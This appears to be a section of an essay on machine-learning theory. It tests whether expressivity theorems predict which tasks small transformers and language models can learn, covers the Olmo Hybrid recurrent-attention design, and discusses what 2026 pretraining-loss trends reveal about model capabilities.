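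A correct "hard" label can still have the wrong explanation, and parity is the clearest case. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP all label it hard because no single device of the kind they describe computes parity at every length. But the trained transformers already failed at eight bits. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and each of the three theories allows any function on a finite set of strings, so none of them rules out parity at that size. With 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data itself was between 49.7% and 59.1%. The networks couldn't even fit what they had seen, which is a failure of optimization. Sensitivity is the theory closest to this mechanism. (Hahn and Rofin did get some transformers to fit parity at fixed lengths up to 30, so the failure at eight bits also depends on the training setup.)

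C-RASP's high score has a similar problem. Its programs move information between positions only by counting, so they can't look something up at a position that depends on the input's content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for a family of retrieval tasks with a parameter $m$, a single ordinary attention head of width proportional to $m$ is enough, while every C-RASP program needs size at least about $2^m/m$. For $m=20$, that is roughly 52,000, ignoring constants.

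C-RASP has no content-dependent lookup, so it labels seven of the tasks hard. Two of those labels were wrong, since the small transformers learned both index and the single lookup. The other five were right: all/any and parity over named positions, the double and triple lookups, and edge existence. But if the architecture can do lookups, a lack of them can't explain the five failures. A version of C-RASP with lookups added would be more realistic, but it would presumably label all seven tasks easy, gaining two matches and losing five, which would lower its score to 13.

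Small transformers failed to learn edge existence, which only requires checking whether a queried edge is in a list. They could learn it when Altabaa and colleagues supervised them on every edge instead of only on the final answer, so the architecture could represent the task but the final answer alone had provided too little training signal. On binary addition, accuracy kept improving with more data and varied widely between random initializations, which suggests that learning was the obstacle there too.

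Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all wrongly predict that majority is hard for transformers. They assume attention that selects a fixed number of positions and can't average over the whole input, which rules majority out. Real attention does average, and the small transformers learned majority and generalized to longer inputs. The theorems still hold for the models they describe, but those models lack an important ability of real transformers.

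None of the theories accounts for how position encoding affects length generalization, though the effect was large. Sinusoidal codes worked for the index task over a limited range, and relative codes worked for the single lookup. The only network that generalized on brackets of unlimited depth had no position code. C-RASP fits this last case well, since its program for the task only counts brackets, which a network can do by averaging uniformly. However, four of the five random starts with that configuration failed.

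### Language models with and without reasoning

Without reasoning, the language models passed only two tasks at size 128, all/any and edge existence. At least five of the 15 failures can't be due to limits of the architecture, because a four-layer transformer trained from scratch learned those tasks at sizes up to 256. The five are majority, index, the single lookup and both bracket tasks with limited depth. The language models must fail on them for some other reason, such as their training data or the way they split text into tokens. For the bracket tasks, Altabaa and colleagues suspect the answer format, which required the set of possible next symbols at every position.

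However, small transformers failed to learn edge existence from final answers, while a language model performed the task from a description and three examples.

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most settings up to size 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition, and one version of the all/any task over three named positions. The seven theories concern a single pass through the network, so this result doesn't contradict them, but it limits how useful their predictions are. A user who wants to know whether a model can do a task usually cares about the model with reasoning, and 15 "hard" grades out of 17 would be a poor guide to what that model can do.

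### A model designed with an expressivity theorem in mind

Researchers can use a theory of expressivity to explain failures after the fact or to guide the design of an architecture. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the latter at a realistic scale in *Olmo Hybrid*. They started from Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer with 6.8 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet.

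Hybrid models combine attention and recurrence because the two have complementary weaknesses. In a single pass, a transformer can't robustly track a state that changes with every token, like the position of a ball under shuffled cups. A recurrent layer can, but its fixed-size memory makes copying and recall difficult. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can represent some problems related to running code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can represent alone. Small hybrids also learned these problems.

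One design choice came straight from this kind of theory. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores a matrix, and a version that stores a single number $s$ shows the idea. Each new token changes it to

$$s_{\text{new}}=\alpha(1-2\beta)\,s+v,$$

where the network computes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both between 0 and 1, and $v$ from the token. Suppose a start symbol stores a 1. If every later 1 in the input sets $\beta$ close to 1, it multiplies $s$ by nearly $-1$, and if every 0 sets $\beta$ close to 0, it leaves $s$ nearly unchanged. After 1011 the sign has flipped three times, so $s$ is negative and the parity is odd. The original Gated DeltaNet has $1-\beta$ in place of $1-2\beta$. That factor is always positive, so the sign could never flip. Doubling $\beta$ costs nothing and makes parity easy to represent.

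Merrill and colleagues then trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, with data and settings close to those of Olmo 3. It reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. Later results were more mixed:

| Score | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
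| Mathematics, after further training on selected data | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, same stage | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions), same stage | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| LBPP (Python programming), same stage | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| RULER (long texts, 64,000 tokens), after training on long texts | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The last row uses the same method of extending the context for both models. With a different method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

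This is good evidence that the hybrid is the better architecture at this size, but it is much less clear that greater expressivity is the reason. The theorem is about problems like running code, but the largest gain in the table outside long texts is on exam questions, and the hybrid's code scores were lower after pretraining and about equal later. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because writing a program isn't the same as tracking its execution. Recurrent layers also differ from attention in ways other than expressivity. From the start of training, they treat recent tokens differently from distant ones, and they may be easier or harder to optimize. Comparing two hybrids that differ only in whether they double $\beta$ would isolate the effect of expressivity.

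Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear why being able to express particular formal problems should help on unrelated tasks. They offer a theoretical argument that greater expressivity can make learning more efficient in general, and their smaller, fully controlled experiments confirm that hybrids need less data than transformers. The theorem gave a reason to try the hybrid design, but experiments were needed to show that the design was good.

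### Measured loss as evidence about training

Training curves address how close a real training run gets to the target, which expressivity theorems leave open. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports such data for OpenAI's base models, meaning the models right after pretraining on text. It gives their log-perplexity, the usual training loss, on some of OpenAI's own code that the company had held out from training.

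Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the pretraining losses of 13 models for the evaluation group METR. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since a break in the trend in February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by about 17%.

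The entropy of the text adds the same amount to every model's loss, so if the sample is representative, the whole fall in loss is a fall in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the newer models are closer to the distribution of that code. A measured loss also shows more than an existence theorem does, because it shows both that good parameters exist in a model someone could afford to train and that training reached them.

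Universal approximation can't explain why progress sped up when it did, because the theorem was just as true in 2023 as in 2026. The cause must be a change in the networks' size, how much they can express at a given size, the data, or the training procedure.

Training data may matter a great deal, even though it does not change the model class. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of a model design and a public data set from 2019 to 2025. At their largest training budget, better data cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that curated data may help large models less, and that the main value of model research was to make larger training runs possible.

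The cause of the 2026 break is disputed. A forum comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests a mundane default hypothesis, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out code is small. It also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, which could distort a loss per token. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026 by itself.

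### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws are the best tool for predicting loss. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss falls along a power law as the model, the data set or the amount of computation grows. Researchers can fit the curve to small training runs and extrapolate to a large one. Because a power law flattens, the yearly improvement should shrink if budgets grow steadily. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that scale jumped or that something other than scale changed. The laws are empirical and hold for a given training recipe, so they can't predict when somebody will find a better one.

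Predicting abilities from loss is harder. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki from Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures, which use OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks:

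| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses differ by no more than 0.002, yet the scores span 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3's base model but scores 12 points lower. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

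This makes sense because pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for getting tasks right. A model that matches the distribution closely may do well or badly on the tasks. The o-series models also write out long reasoning before they answer, so they use many passes through the network where GPT-4o would use few.

The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices show no break matching the one in the loss. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress on the research group Epoch AI's capability index did speed up by 90% in April 2024, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but OpenAI's pretraining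 loss was hardly changing then. That was roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

Even for a base model, the average loss over all tokens doesn't show which abilities the model has. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on some skill, such as carrying a digit correctly, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only $\ln 9/1000\approx0.0022$. It would fall by about the same amount if every token's probability rose by 0.2%, which need not involve any particular new skill. A scaling law could predict the fall in both cases without distinguishing them. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

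A low enough loss would guarantee abilities, because a model that matches the distribution of expert text produces expert text. But the loss would have to be extremely close to the entropy of the text. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is their Kullback–Leibler divergence. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 for 100-token passages this way requires a loss within 0.0002 per token of the entropy. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about a hundred times that much in a typical year before 2026. Nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, so nobody can say how far the current models are from it.
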